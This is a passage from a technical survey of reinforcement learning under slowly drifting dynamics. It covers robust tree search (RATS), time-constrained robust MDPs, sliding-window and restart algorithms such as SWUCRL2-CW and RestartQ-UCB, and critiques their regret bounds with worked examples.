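Lecarpentier and Rachelson made planning with a rate limit practical for small problems by having the planner look only a few steps ahead. The planner starts from the *snapshot*, their name for the exact current model, which it receives at every step.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures change as the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability $x$ over a distance $\ell$ takes work $x\ell$. Unlike the L1 distance, it depends on how far apart the states are. On a grid, moving probability to the next cell counts for less than moving the same amount across the map. Under the rate limit, each row moves by at most $L_p$ per step, and a similar constant, $L_R$, limits the change in expected rewards.

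Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), repeats these steps:

1. Get the snapshot for the current time $t_0$.
2. Build a tree of everything that could happen over the next few steps, alternating between the agent's actions and their random outcomes.
3. Give each leaf of the tree an estimated value.
4. Work backwards. For an action taken $k$ steps from now, use the worst kernel within Wasserstein distance $kL_p$ of the snapshot, and lower the expected reward by $kL_R$.
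5. Where the agent has a choice, keep the value of the best action.
6. Take the best first action, observe the new state and start again with a new snapshot.

The set of kernels is a ball that grows with time. Its radius is zero at the first step, so RATS plans that step with the current kernel instead of a worst case. The delivery agent's choice affects only the next trip, so RATS would take the shortcut whenever its current probability exceeds 0.6. The worst-case reasoning matters when an action commits the agent to later steps, such as setting out across a bridge that may become slippery.

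Step 4 relaxes the rate limit. Under a true rate limit, each kernel has to be close to the one before it, so nature's choices depend on each other and the search becomes very hard. RATS requires only that each future kernel be close enough to the snapshot. With an L1 limit of 0.01 per step, the shortcut's probability can lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.0 after 20 steps. The relaxed version lets it be 0.8 at step 20 and 1.0 at step 21, a jump of 40 times the limit. Since the relaxation only gives nature more options, a guarantee that holds in the relaxed problem also holds in the real one. The relaxation may make the planner too cautious in problems where nature gains from sudden reversals. It makes no difference in the delivery example, because nature's best choice there is always to lower the probability.

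A second simplification errs in the other direction. Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a formula for the worst kernel in the ball: shift probability from all outcomes, in proportion, towards the worst one until the kernel reaches the edge of the ball. This is correct for two outcomes but not in general. Suppose three states are all 1 apart and have values 10, 5 and 0, and the snapshot gives the first two probability 0.5 each. With a radius of 0.1, the formula lowers the expected value by 0.75, but moving 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst lowers it by 1. A planner that relies on the formula can therefore overestimate its guarantee, though solving a small linear program at each node would fix this.

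The larger problem is the amount of computation. Each extra step of depth multiplies the size of the tree by up to $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, the number of states times the number of actions. A shallow tree takes less computation, but it relies heavily on the estimates at its leaves. If those estimates are off by at most $\delta$, the value at the root of a tree of depth $d$ is off by at most $\gamma^{d}\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a depth of 6, more than half of the leaf error can remain at the root.

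Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with a goal on each side of the start, each worth +1, and holes worth −1. The right goal was closer. Moves were reliable at first, but one or both of the bridges leading to the goals became slippery over time, until a step left or right had a 0.45 probability of slipping up and the same probability of slipping down. They compared RATS with a planner that treats each snapshot as permanent and one that knows the whole future. The tree was deep enough to reach the end of every run, so leaf estimates did not affect the results.

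The snapshot planner always set off to the right. It did well when the left bridge deteriorated and badly when the right one did. RATS always set off to the left, where the longer path was safer, and its return varied less. It also had the best average over the worst 5% of runs, better even than the planner that knew the future, which maximised the average over all runs.

This shows that RATS is cautious, but gives little evidence about whether a tight rate limit helps. The experiment used $L_p = 1$. If neighbouring cells are 1 apart, nature can move all the probability by one cell after one step and two cells after two, so the planner was guarding against almost any slip. An ordinary rectangular set might have led to much the same behaviour.

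### Slowly changing physical parameters

A robot whose joints wear out does not have a separate drift for every state and action. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the whole kernel by a short vector of parameters $\psi$, such as the mass and length of a pendulum, and require that

$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L.$$

Having a few parameters $\psi$ determine the kernel, and letting them move by at most $L$ at each step, ties the rows together and limits how fast they change. It also shrinks the planning problem, since the enlarged state contains these parameters instead of the whole kernel. The Bellman equation is like the one for a variation budget, except that $\psi$ replaces the kernel, each move is capped at $L$, and there is no budget to track. Zouitine and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges to a fixed point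 in the discounted case. The resulting policy depends on both the state and the current parameters.

In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had already limited how disturbances change over time. They treated the problem as a two-player game in which the players see only part of the situation. According to Zouitine and colleagues, these disturbances stay around a nominal kernel, whereas the parameters in their own work can move through a larger set.

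They trained three kinds of agent with neural networks. The "oracle" agent sees the parameters. The "stacked" agent sees the current state and the previous state and action, from which it might infer the parameters. The "vanilla" agent sees only the current state. The convergence proof covers only the oracle. For the other two, a bound limits how fast the worst-case return can change over time, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a kernel that moves by 0.01 per step, it allows a change of 0.9 per step, even though the return can't exceed 10.

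The experiments used five simulated walking and running robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. The limit was $L = 0.001$, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. After training each agent, Zouitine and colleagues trained a new adversary against it under the same limit. They also tested the agents with the parameters held fixed at each of 1,000 settings. Scores in the table are scaled so that TD3, a standard non-robust algorithm, gets 0 and M2TD3, a robust algorithm whose adversary may change the parameters freely at every step, gets 1. Domain randomisation means training on randomly chosen parameters, without an adversary. The three time-constrained agents in the table are versions of M2TD3.

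| Training method | Slow adversary | Fixed parameters, average | Fixed parameters, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| Time-constrained, vanilla | 2.90 | 2.91 | 1.02 |
| Time-constrained, stacked | 2.10 | 2.23 | 0.58 |
| Time-constrained, oracle | 3.07 | 3.12 | 0.39 |

Against the slow adversary, all three time-constrained agents did much better than M2TD3, as expected if M2TD3 prepares for jumps that never happen. They also did well against a randomly moving parameter with a limit 100 times larger. But the first two columns are almost the same, probably because an adversary this slow can do little damage within a run, so the test mostly measures average performance. That would also explain why domain randomisation beats M2TD3 on this test.

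The oracle agent was the best under slow drift, but at the worst fixed setting (last column) it scored well below M2TD3. The vanilla agent matched M2TD3 there on average, though results varied widely between robots, and on the four-legged "Ant" it did no better than TD3. Scores also varied a lot between training runs. A planner that relies on a rate limit gives up protection against bad conditions that are present from the start, unless it also trains for them.

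Later work lets the limit vary. In *TCRL* (2026), the permitted disturbance depends on the size of the previous one, so an attack can build up gradually. The adversary corrupts the agent's observations but does not change the dynamics, so the method does not directly address drift.

### Faster search, and planning without a snapshot

In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised RATS for assuming that the agent knows the current dynamics, and for staying pessimistic about parts of the environment the agent has had time to learn. They also thought sudden changes were more realistic than changes with a limited rate because, for example, a model of city traffic already includes the gradual daily variation. In their setting, the agent finds out that a change has happened but not what it was.

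Their first step was to replace the full tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more time on promising ones. In the risk-averse version, each sampled action leads to whichever next state currently looks worst. This is faster than RATS but even more pessimistic, because the choice of next state ignores both the limit on the rate of drift and the transition probabilities. The full algorithm, ADA-MCTS, uses this pessimistic sampling where its learned model is still uncertain and ordinary sampling elsewhere.

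Luo and colleagues compared ADA-MCTS with RATS in three small grid worlds, including a modified bridge. They changed the probability that the agent's moves worked as intended from 0.7 to values between 0.4 and 1. ADA-MCTS scored higher than RATS in 16 of the 18 settings, even though RATS had the true new dynamics and ADA-MCTS had to learn them. ADA-MCTS took 4 to 7 seconds per decision, compared with 20 to 25 for RATS.

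Some of this advantage comes from the short horizon of RATS. Luo and colleagues limited its depth to 3, compared with 6 in the original bridge experiment, because deeper trees took hours per decision. The dynamics also stayed fixed after each change, so RATS planned for further drift that did not occur. On the bridge with perfectly reliable moves, RATS earned nothing despite being given the true dynamics, while ordinary Monte Carlo search given the same dynamics earned 0.73.

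Two recent papers make robust tree search more efficient, though neither includes a drift limit. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) plans using only the next states sampled so far and tracks the probability it has left out, which gives a definite bound on the error whenever the search stops. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) proves that a robust version of Monte Carlo tree search converges. In that paper, "non-stationary" describes the value estimates inside the tree, which shift as the search proceeds, not the environment. The bridge remains a common test for drift, and *NS-Gym* (2025), a collection of simulated environments with changing dynamics, includes a version of it.

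## How do sliding-window algorithms learn when the budget is known?

Most planners in the previous section receive the current kernel, but a learner has to estimate it from experience, and drift makes older experience misleading. The simplest solution is a *sliding window*, where the learner bases its estimates on only the $W$ most recent steps. A learner that knows the variation budget can choose $W$ before the run starts.

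### How long should the window be?

Suppose the delivery agent takes the shortcut on every trip and estimates its success probability by the success rate over the last $W$ trips. If the probability moves by at most $v$ per trip, the oldest trip in the window is out of date by at most $vW$, so drift shifts the average by no more than that. Chance adds a second error. The standard deviation of an average of $W$ successes and failures is at most $1/(2\sqrt W)$, so the average usually lies within $1/\sqrt W$ of its expected value. The total error is then at most about

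$$vW + \frac{1}{\sqrt W}.$$

A longer window reduces noise but includes older data. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best length, $W = (1/(2v))^{2/3}$. This is about 63 trips for $v = 0.001$, with an error of 0.19, and about 1,357 trips for $v = 0.00001$, with an error of 0.04. At the best length the error is about $1.9\,v^{1/3}$, so drift a hundred times slower reduces the error by a factor of less than five.

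A variation budget limits the total movement instead of the speed, but much the same calculation works. Let $B$ be a cap on the total movement of the success probability. When the probability changes by $x$, the estimate can be off by up to $x$ until the old trips have left the window, which takes $W$ trips. Over a run of $T$ trips the errors therefore add up to at most about

$$WB + \frac{T}{\sqrt W},$$

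which is smallest at $W = (T/(2B))^{2/3}$, where it equals about $1.9\,B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

The regret is of the same order. An optimistic bandit algorithm adds a noise margin to each action's estimate and takes the action with the highest sum. On each step it loses at most about twice the drift in the window plus twice the margin of the action it took. The data in the window are spread over all $A$ actions. For this case Cheung and colleagues give a window of $A^{1/3}(T/B_r)^{2/3}$ and a regret of order $(AB_r)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches the best possible rate for bandits.

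For the shortcut whose success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.3 halfway through the run, $B$ is 0.6. Over a million trips, the best window is about 8,900 trips, and the formula gives a loss of about 16,000 successes, or 1.6% of the run. An agent that never leaves the shortcut loses 150,000. Over 1,000 trips, the formula gives a loss of about 160, more than the 150 lost by never switching, so a bound of this kind is useful only for long runs.

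The window also makes the agent recheck routes it has abandoned. Once it switches to the safe route, its shortcut trips drop out of the window, the noise margin for the shortcut grows, and eventually the agent tries it again. It will therefore notice if the shortcut recovers, but it must regularly take a route that may still be bad. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studies how much of the regret remains when rewards have little noise. Estimation then takes fewer samples, but the agent still has to monitor actions that may improve while it is not using them.

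These guarantees apply to a single window length fixed in advance. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn skills on changing websites, includes such a bound. Its proof picks the window length that minimises a formula that depends on the budget. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for all window lengths simultaneously, so it does not cover choosing the best window after comparing results from several.

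### Diameter

In a bandit the agent can try any action at any time. In an MDP it must first reach the state where the action is available. The diameter, defined earlier in words, measures how hard that can be:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to get from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

The delivery agent's diameter of 2.5 comes from going from "on time" to "late" when the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.9. The fastest way to become late is then the safe route, which fails with probability 0.4 and so takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps on average. The diameter includes this case because its definition covers every pair of states, even when the destination is undesirable.

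The diameter affects regret in two ways. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the long version of Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu's work, explains that a learner needs samples of every action in every state, and collecting them takes longer when states are hard to reach. The diameter also determines how much an error in the kernel matters. If the agent can get from any state to any other in $D$ steps, it loses at most about $D$ steps' worth of reward by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. The proofs bound this loss by $2D$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in a row of the kernel can distort the agent's plans by up to $2D\varepsilon$ per step.

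Here $D$ must bound the value differences in the model the agent plans with, which a small diameter in the real environment does not guarantee.

### SWUCRL2-CW, line by line

Cheung and colleagues' algorithm, Sliding Window UCRL2 with Confidence Widening (SWUCRL2-CW), adds a window and a parameter, $\eta$, to the optimistic algorithm UCRL2. One of their motivating examples is a company that sells used cars at daily auctions. The state is the number of cars in stock, the action is how many to list, and the dealers' bidding drifts for reasons outside the company's control.

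The algorithm takes as inputs $W$, $\eta$, the run length $T$, and the states and actions. It divides the run into episodes and follows one stationary policy in each. At the start of an episode, at time $\tau$, it does the following.

1. **Count.** For each state-action pair, let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent visited it in the $W$ steps before $\tau$, and let $N^+(s,a)$ be the same number or 1, whichever is larger.
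2. **Estimate.** Compute the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ over those visits, and the fraction $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$ of them that led to each next state.
3. **Build confidence regions.** Accept every reward within $2\sqrt{2\log(SAT/\delta)/N^+(s,a)}$ of $\hat r(s,a)$, where $\delta$ sets the permitted probability of error. Accept every row $q$ with
$$\lVert q - \hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N^+(s,a)}} + \eta.$$
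4. **Plan optimistically.** Find the model in these regions with the highest long-run average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
5. **Act.** Follow that policy until the time is a multiple of $W$, or until the agent has visited some pair as many times in this episode as $N^+$ says it did in the window before the episode.

The square root in step 3 accounts for noise, as in UCRL2. The constant $\eta$ is the confidence widening, which applies only to the kernel.

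Step 4 uses *extended value iteration*, which is part of UCRL2. Starting from $u_0 = 0$, it repeats

$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ \max_{r}\, r(s,a) + \max_{q} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,u_i(s') \Big\},$$

with $r$ and $q$ ranging over the confidence regions. This is the robust Bellman equation with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum and without discounting. The best $q$ is easy to find: move probability from the states with the lowest values to the state with the highest until the row reaches the edge of its region. A radius of 0.4 allows the algorithm to move 0.2. The iteration stops once $u$ grows by almost the same amount in every state, to within $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. That amount is the optimistic average reward per step, and the maximising actions form the policy.

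The first ending rule in step 5 makes the agent update its policy at least every $W$ steps. The second also ends an episode when the agent has gathered enough data on some pair to improve its estimate noticeably. A single pair can trigger the second rule at most about $2 + \log_2 W$ times in $W$ steps, which keeps the agent from changing its policy too often. Each change can leave the agent in a state that suits the old policy better than the new one.

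### A model that was never true

Without $\eta$, the algorithm would simply be UCRL2 with a sliding window. Cheung and colleagues use a two-state example to show why the usual proof fails for that combination.

The agent chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ in state 1, and $b_1$ or $b_2$ in state 2. Under kernel $p^1$, actions $a_1$ and $b_1$ stay in the same state, while $a_2$ and $b_2$ cross to the other one. Under $p^2$ it is the other way round. Each kernel always has an action that crosses with certainty, so each has diameter 1. Now take a window of $W = 4n$ steps in which the following happens:

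| Steps | Kernel | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to $n$ | $p^1$ | $a_1$ | Stays in 1 |
| $n+1$ | $p^2$ | $a_1$ | Crosses to 2 |
| $n+2$ to $2n$ | $p^2$ | $b_2$ | Stays in 2 |
| $2n+1$ to $3n$ | $p^1$ | $b_1$ | Stays in 2 |
| $3n+1$ | $p^2$ | $b_1$ | Crosses to 1 |
| $3n+2$ to $4n$ | $p^2$ | $a_2$ | Stays in 1 |

With $W = 400$, the agent has seen $a_1$ and $b_1$ cross once in 101 attempts each, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ never cross in 99 attempts each. Under the estimated kernel, crossing takes 101 steps on average. In general, the estimated diameter is $W/4 + 1$, which grows linearly with the window. The kernel changes only three times, which uses 6 units of budget whatever the window length.

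This example has no noise, and each estimate accurately records what the agent saw. But the agent tried different actions at different times. It took $a_1$ mostly while $a_1$ left the state unchanged and $a_2$ only while $a_2$ left the state unchanged, and the estimate combines the resulting transition rows into a kernel that never existed. The learner creates this combination by accident, whereas robust planners accept such combinations deliberately when they replace an uncertainty set with its rectangular extension.

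Choosing the most favourable kernel in the ordinary confidence region doesn't solve the problem, because the region shrinks as data accumulate. Cheung and colleagues show that every kernel in the region has a diameter of at least order $\sqrt{W/\log W}$. For a window of 40,000 steps in a run of a million, with $\delta = 0.05$, the estimated diameter is 10,001 and the smallest diameter in the region is about 12.

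The usual regret bound multiplies errors in the kernel by the diameter, so it becomes very weak here. However, the example does not prove that the plain sliding-window algorithm suffers high regret. Cheung and colleagues chose the sequence of policies to produce the bad estimate, and the algorithm might not choose that sequence.

### What widening does

Suppose that every row of the kernel stayed within $\eta$ of its value at the episode's start during the preceding $W$ steps. The average of the true rows over the window is then within $\eta$ of the current row. With high probability, the estimate is within the noise radius of that average, so the widened region contains the current kernel. This kernel's diameter is at most $D_{\max}$, the largest diameter of any true kernel in the run. Extended value iteration may choose a different kernel, but because the region contains the current one,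 the values it computes for any two states differ by at most $2D_{\max}$.

If some row did move further than $\eta$, the region may miss the current kernel. The proof treats such an episode as failed and counts a full unit of regret for each of its steps. The budget limits how often this can happen, because each failure needs a change of more than $\eta$ within the last $W$ steps. To avoid counting the same change twice, the proof selects failed episodes that start more than $W$ steps apart, and there are at most $B_p/\eta$ of these. Every other failed episode starts within $W$ steps after a selected one, and no episode lasts longer than $W$ steps, so the failures cover at most $2B_pW/\eta$ steps in total.

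The two-state example falls under this allowance. Widening by 0.1 would not bring the true kernel into the region, because the rows jump by 2. But repeating these jumps in every window would use at least 6 units of budget per window, so the budget would soon run out. Widening puts the true kernel back in the region when the drift is slow enough that the changes over a window add up to less than $\eta$.

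### The theorem and its rate

With probability $1 - O(\delta)$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of SWUCRL2-CW is at most the sum of these amounts:

| Source of regret | Amount |
|---|---|
| Allowance for failures | $B_pW/\eta$ |
| Planning with a wider region on every step | $D_{\max}\,\eta\,T$ |
| Outdated data | $(B_r + D_{\max}B_p)\,W$ |
| Noise in the estimates | $D_{\max}S\sqrt A\,T/\sqrt W$ |
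| Changes of policy | $D_{\max}SAT/W$ |
| Chance in the transitions, and approximate planning | $D_{\max}\sqrt T$ |

Cheung and colleagues choose

$$W^* = \frac{3\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{1/2}}{(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/2}}, \qquad \eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{(B_p+1)\,W^*}{T}},$$

which gives a regret of order

$$D_{\max}\,(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}.$$

The exponent 3/4 follows from how the regret terms depend on $B$, $T$, $W$ and $\eta$. Failures contribute $BW/\eta$, which shrinks as $\eta$ grows, but a larger $\eta$ also adds regret of $T\eta$. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{BW/T}$, where each is $\sqrt{BWT}$. Balancing this against the noise term $T/\sqrt W$ gives $W = \sqrt{T/B}$ and a total of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Widening causes this slower rate, because without the two terms that contain $\eta$, the balance would be the same as in the bandit, with a regret of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

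For the delivery agent with one drop of 0.6 in a million steps, $B_p$ is 1.2 in L1 distance, and the formulas give a window of about 4,500 steps and an $\eta$ of 0.10. Even if every step in the window visited the same state-action pair, the noise radius would be 0.25 for $\delta = 0.05$. Adding $\eta$ leaves the success probability uncertain by about ±0.18. The final regret formula gives about 216,000 before constants and logarithms, which is more than the 150,000 lost by never leaving the shortcut. At $10^{12}$ steps, the formula gives a regret of about 0.7% of the number of steps. The theorem shows that learning is possible under slow drift in the long run, but it gives little information about runs of ordinary length.

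Cheung and colleagues show in the long version of the paper that the agent can achieve low regret without widening if, for every starting state and target state, a single action leads from one to the other with at least a fixed probability throughout the run. The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, because the crossing action keeps changing. The delivery example does, because the safe route always leads to "on time" with probability 0.6 and to "late" with probability 0.4. Cheung and colleagues also show that the condition holds in inventory control under a mild assumption about demand.

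### If the kernel changes only a few times

Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards and Transitions*, had already combined a sliding window with optimistic learning. They bound the regret against the optimal non-stationary policy and also the number of steps on which the agent acts suboptimally. The second guarantee is useful to anyone who cares about how many bad decisions follow a change. Their setting is piecewise stationary, with at most $\ell$ changes, and Cheung and colleagues give their regret bound as

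$$(\ell A)^{1/3}\,(D_{\max}\,S\,T)^{2/3}.$$

A rough calculation reproduces the bound. For $W$ steps after each of the $\ell$ changes, the window mixes old and new data, so the calculation counts these $\ell W$ steps as lost. At all other times, the window contains only data from the current kernel, the ordinary confidence region contains that kernel, and noise adds about $D_{\max}S\sqrt A\,T/\sqrt W$ to the regret. Choosing $W$ to balance the two amounts gives the bound. The two-state problem can arise only in the steps already counted as lost, so the confidence region does not need widening.

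For the single drop in the delivery example, the bound is about 37,000 over a million steps, compared with 216,000 for SWUCRL2-CW, so knowledge that the drift consists of a few sudden changes is worth using. If the shortcut instead slides from 0.9 to 0.3 over the whole run, the kernel changes at almost every step. Then $\ell$ is close to $T$ and the bound exceeds $T$, while the guarantee for SWUCRL2-CW stays the same because the slide uses the same budget of 1.2.

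### Fading out old data

A window gives full weight to an observation for $W$ steps and then drops it. A *discounted* estimate instead multiplies the weight of every old observation by a factor $\omega$ slightly below 1 each time a new one arrives. The weights add up to at most $1/(1-\omega)$, which takes the place of the window length, so $\omega = 0.99$ corresponds roughly to a window of 100 steps. For a table of counts, discounting requires the learner to store only running totals rather than the last $W$ steps.

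Discounting does not avoid the two-state problem, since a discounted average also combines rows from different times. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) avoids it by using an episodic setting, with $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and a new starting state for each episode. No state's value can exceed $H$, whatever the estimated kernel is, so $H$ gives the bound that SWUCRL2-CW needs the diameter for.

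They also assume a *linear* MDP, in which the rewards and the kernel are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. This allows the agent to generalise across states instead of learning each row separately. Before each episode, their algorithm, OPT-WLSVI, works backwards from step $H$. At each step it fits a regression, with more weight on recent episodes, that predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then adds a bonus for actions whose features have little recent data, and caps the result at $H$. During the episode it takes the action with the highest estimate. The regret is of order

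$$d^{5/4} H^2 \Delta^{1/4} K^{3/4},$$

where $\Delta$ is the variation budget over the episodes. In terms of the total number of steps, $T = HK$, this is $d^{5/4}H^{5/4}\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The method is slow on long runs because each new episode requires it to re-evaluate the next states of all earlier ones, so the total computation grows with $K^2$.

The exponent is again 3/4, even though there is no widening. This time the regression causes it, as the simpler case of linear bandits shows. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) analysed a sliding window for linear bandits and stated a regret of order $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They relied on a lemma stating that the error caused by drift is at most the total drift within the window. Touati and Vincent found a mistake in its proof that three later papers had repeated, and gave counterexamples.

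Suppose two actions have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the second feature has no effect on the reward. The learner tries the first action many times and then the second many times. In between, the true weight of the first feature rises by 0.01, so the second action's rewards are 0.01 higher. The regression fits this difference by giving the second feature a weight of 0.1, an error ten times the drift. As in the two-state example, the learner has combined data from different times into a model that was not correct at any time.

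Touati and Vincent corrected the analysis, but their correction multiplies the drift term by a factor of order $\sqrt{dW}$. The term then grows as $W^{3/2}B$ instead of $WB$, and choosing $W$ to balance it against $T/\sqrt W$ gives a regret bound of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Ordinary bandits keep the $T^{2/3}$ rate because each action's estimate is a plain average of its own rewards.

### Recent extensions

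Two papers from 2025 build on SWUCRL2-CW, but neither theorem can be taken at face value.

*Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee* (Hung, Hsieh and Wang, 2025) applies this approach to *restless bandits*. For example, a clinic might have $N$ patients, each with a condition that changes whether or not anyone intervenes, and enough staff to contact only a few each day. If each patient has two possible conditions, modelling 20 patients as a single MDP requires about a million states. The paper's algorithm, NS-Whittle, instead keeps a separate window and widening term for each patient, and decides whom to contact using the same penalty per intervention for every patient. The stated regret is of order $N^2B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

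Separate windows make sense because some patients' dynamics may change faster than others'. But the regret compares policies only from the states the agent reaches, so it does not fully count the harm of letting patients get into a bad state. The analysis also assumes that the optimal price stays bounded and that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Finally, the theorem as printed holds with probability at least $1 - 6\delta' - N/\delta$, which is negative for any $\delta$ below 1 and so guarantees nothing. The last term is probably a misprint for one proportional to $N\delta$.

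In *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dam tries to exploit patterns in the drift. Rain, for example, slows many roads at once, so a single number could describe the change in many rows of the kernel. The paper assumes that a few such factors, plus occasional isolated shocks, account for all changes in the kernel. Its algorithm, SVUCRL, estimates the factors, forecasts their next values and widens each row's confidence region according to how much that row has recently changed. Dam claims that its regret grows only as $\sqrt T$.

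The claim contradicts a lower bound for bandit problems. The assumption restricts only the kernel, so rewards may drift in any way the budget allows. Reward drift enters the bound through the term $L_{\max}B_r$, where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest episode, and the user may cap episodes at $\sqrt T$ steps. For a fixed budget the whole bound is then of order $\sqrt T$, even in a plain bandit problem, where no algorithm can guarantee better than order $T^{2/3}$. The error seems to lie in the pseudocode's reward estimates, which average over the whole run and have confidence regions that don't allow for drift. After an action's reward falls suddenly, the learner can therefore go on overrating it for a long time. The paper reports no experiments.

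## How do restart algorithms learn, and when should they restart?

A restart algorithm keeps all its data for a while and then discards everything at once, whereas a sliding window drops one old observation at every step. The simplest kind restarts on a schedule: it splits the run into blocks, uses an ordinary learning algorithm in each, and carries nothing over to the next.

The block length involves much the same trade-off as the window length. Regret from learning a fixed environment over $L$ steps is typically of order $\sqrt L$, so over $T/L$ blocks it totals about $T/\sqrt L$. Drift within the blocks adds at most about $BL$ in total. The best block length is therefore again about $(T/B)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

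### The first bound in terms of total variation

In 2010, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer used restarts to adapt UCRL2 to environments that change a limited number of times. Their bound, like that of Gajane and colleagues, is useless for gradual drift. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) replaced the number of changes with the variation budget and proved the first regret bound in terms of total variation for general MDPs. It compares the learner with the best time-varying policy for the whole run, which avoids the awkward benchmark of frozen kernels.

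Their schedule makes block $i$ last $i^2/B^2$ steps, rounded up, where $B = B_r + B_p$. The blocks grow because longer runs need longer blocks and the schedule does not use the length of the run. For the delivery agent whose shortcut drops once from 0.9 to 0.3, $B$ is 1.2. A million steps then contain about 160 blocks, which grow from one step to about 18,000.

Inside each block, the learner runs UCRL2 with wider confidence regions. For block $i$, the user supplies $V_i^r$ and $V_i^p$, the amounts by which the rewards and the kernel will change during the block, and the algorithm adds them to the confidence radii. With high probability, each region then contains every true model in the block. This limits the planned values in the same way as the confidence widening in SWUCRL2-CW.

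Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is

$$D_{\max}\,S\sqrt A\,(B_r+B_p)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

This beats the $T^{3/4}$ of SWUCRL2-CW because the restart algorithm takes more information as input. SWUCRL2-CW isn't told when the drift will happen, so it widens its regions by the same $\eta$ throughout. In the delivery example $\eta$ is about 0.10, and the widening adds about $D_{\max}\eta T$ = 250,000 to the bound. The restart algorithm widens its regions only in the block that contains the drop, and the loss there is limited because the block is only about 12,000 steps long. But to supply the right numbers, the user must know to within 12,000 steps when the shortcut will fail.

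A cautious user might enter the whole budget for every block. The algorithm would then widen its regions by 1.2 throughout the run, and the bound would grow in proportion to $T$, so it would guarantee nothing.

Another option is to enter zero for every block. Ortner and colleagues show that the rate still holds, but with $D_{\max}$ replaced by the largest diameter of any model that combines rows, or averages of rows, from different times. That diameter can be infinite. Their example resembles the two-state problem that motivates confidence widening. If each action's row comes from the kernel in which that action leaves the state unchanged, the combined model has no way to move between the states.

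In the delivery example, the safe route prevents this, and the largest diameter of any such combination is still 2.5. The algorithm therefore needs only the total budget. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 75,000, compared with 216,000 for SWUCRL2-CW, but both figures leave out large factors. With the published constant of 74 and the logarithm included, the restart bound falls below the total number of steps only after about 300 billion steps.

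### RestartQ-UCB

Both algorithms so far are *model-based*, meaning they estimate the kernel and plan with it. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RestartQ-UCB, a restart algorithm that learns *Q-values* directly, without estimating the kernel. The Q-value $Q_h(s,a)$ estimates the reward the agent can still collect in the episode if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acts well afterwards.

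The setting is episodic, with $H$ steps per episode and $T$ steps in total. The simpler version works as follows:

1. Divide the episodes into equal blocks.
2. At the start of a block, set every $Q_h(s,a)$ to $H-h+1$, the most reward that the remaining steps could give, and clear all counts.
3. At each step, take the action with the highest Q-value. Record the reward and the current value of the next state.
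4. Group the visits to each combination of state, action and step into stages. The first stage has $H$ visits, and each later stage is longer than the previous one by a factor of about $1+1/H$.
5. When a stage ends, add up its average reward, the average value of its next states and a bonus for uncertainty. If this is lower than the old Q-value, replace the old value with it.
6. Set the value of the state to its highest Q-value, and start the next stage.
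7. When the block ends, go back to step 2.

Each update uses only the latest stage, which for $H = 10$ is roughly the last tenth of the visits. If an action the agent is using gets worse, its estimate therefore falls fairly quickly. For this kind of learner, restarts matter most when an abandoned action improves, because step 5 never raises a Q-value and the action's estimate stays low until the next restart.

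The original version of step 5 also adds an allowance for the drift in the block, which again requires block-by-block knowledge of the drift. Mao and colleagues prove that omitting this allowance doesn't change the order of the regret. The allowance is the same for every state and action, so it hardly affects which action looks best. Without it, the Q-values can be too low by an amount proportional to the drift in the block, but the variation budget limits the regret this adds over the run. This works because the setting is episodic, so the proof doesn't need a bound on the diameter.

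A more elaborate version bases the bonus on the observed variance and first learns a rough reference value for each state. Its regret is of order

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3},$$

and it uses about

$$S^{-1/3}A^{-1/3}B^{2/3}T^{1/3}$$

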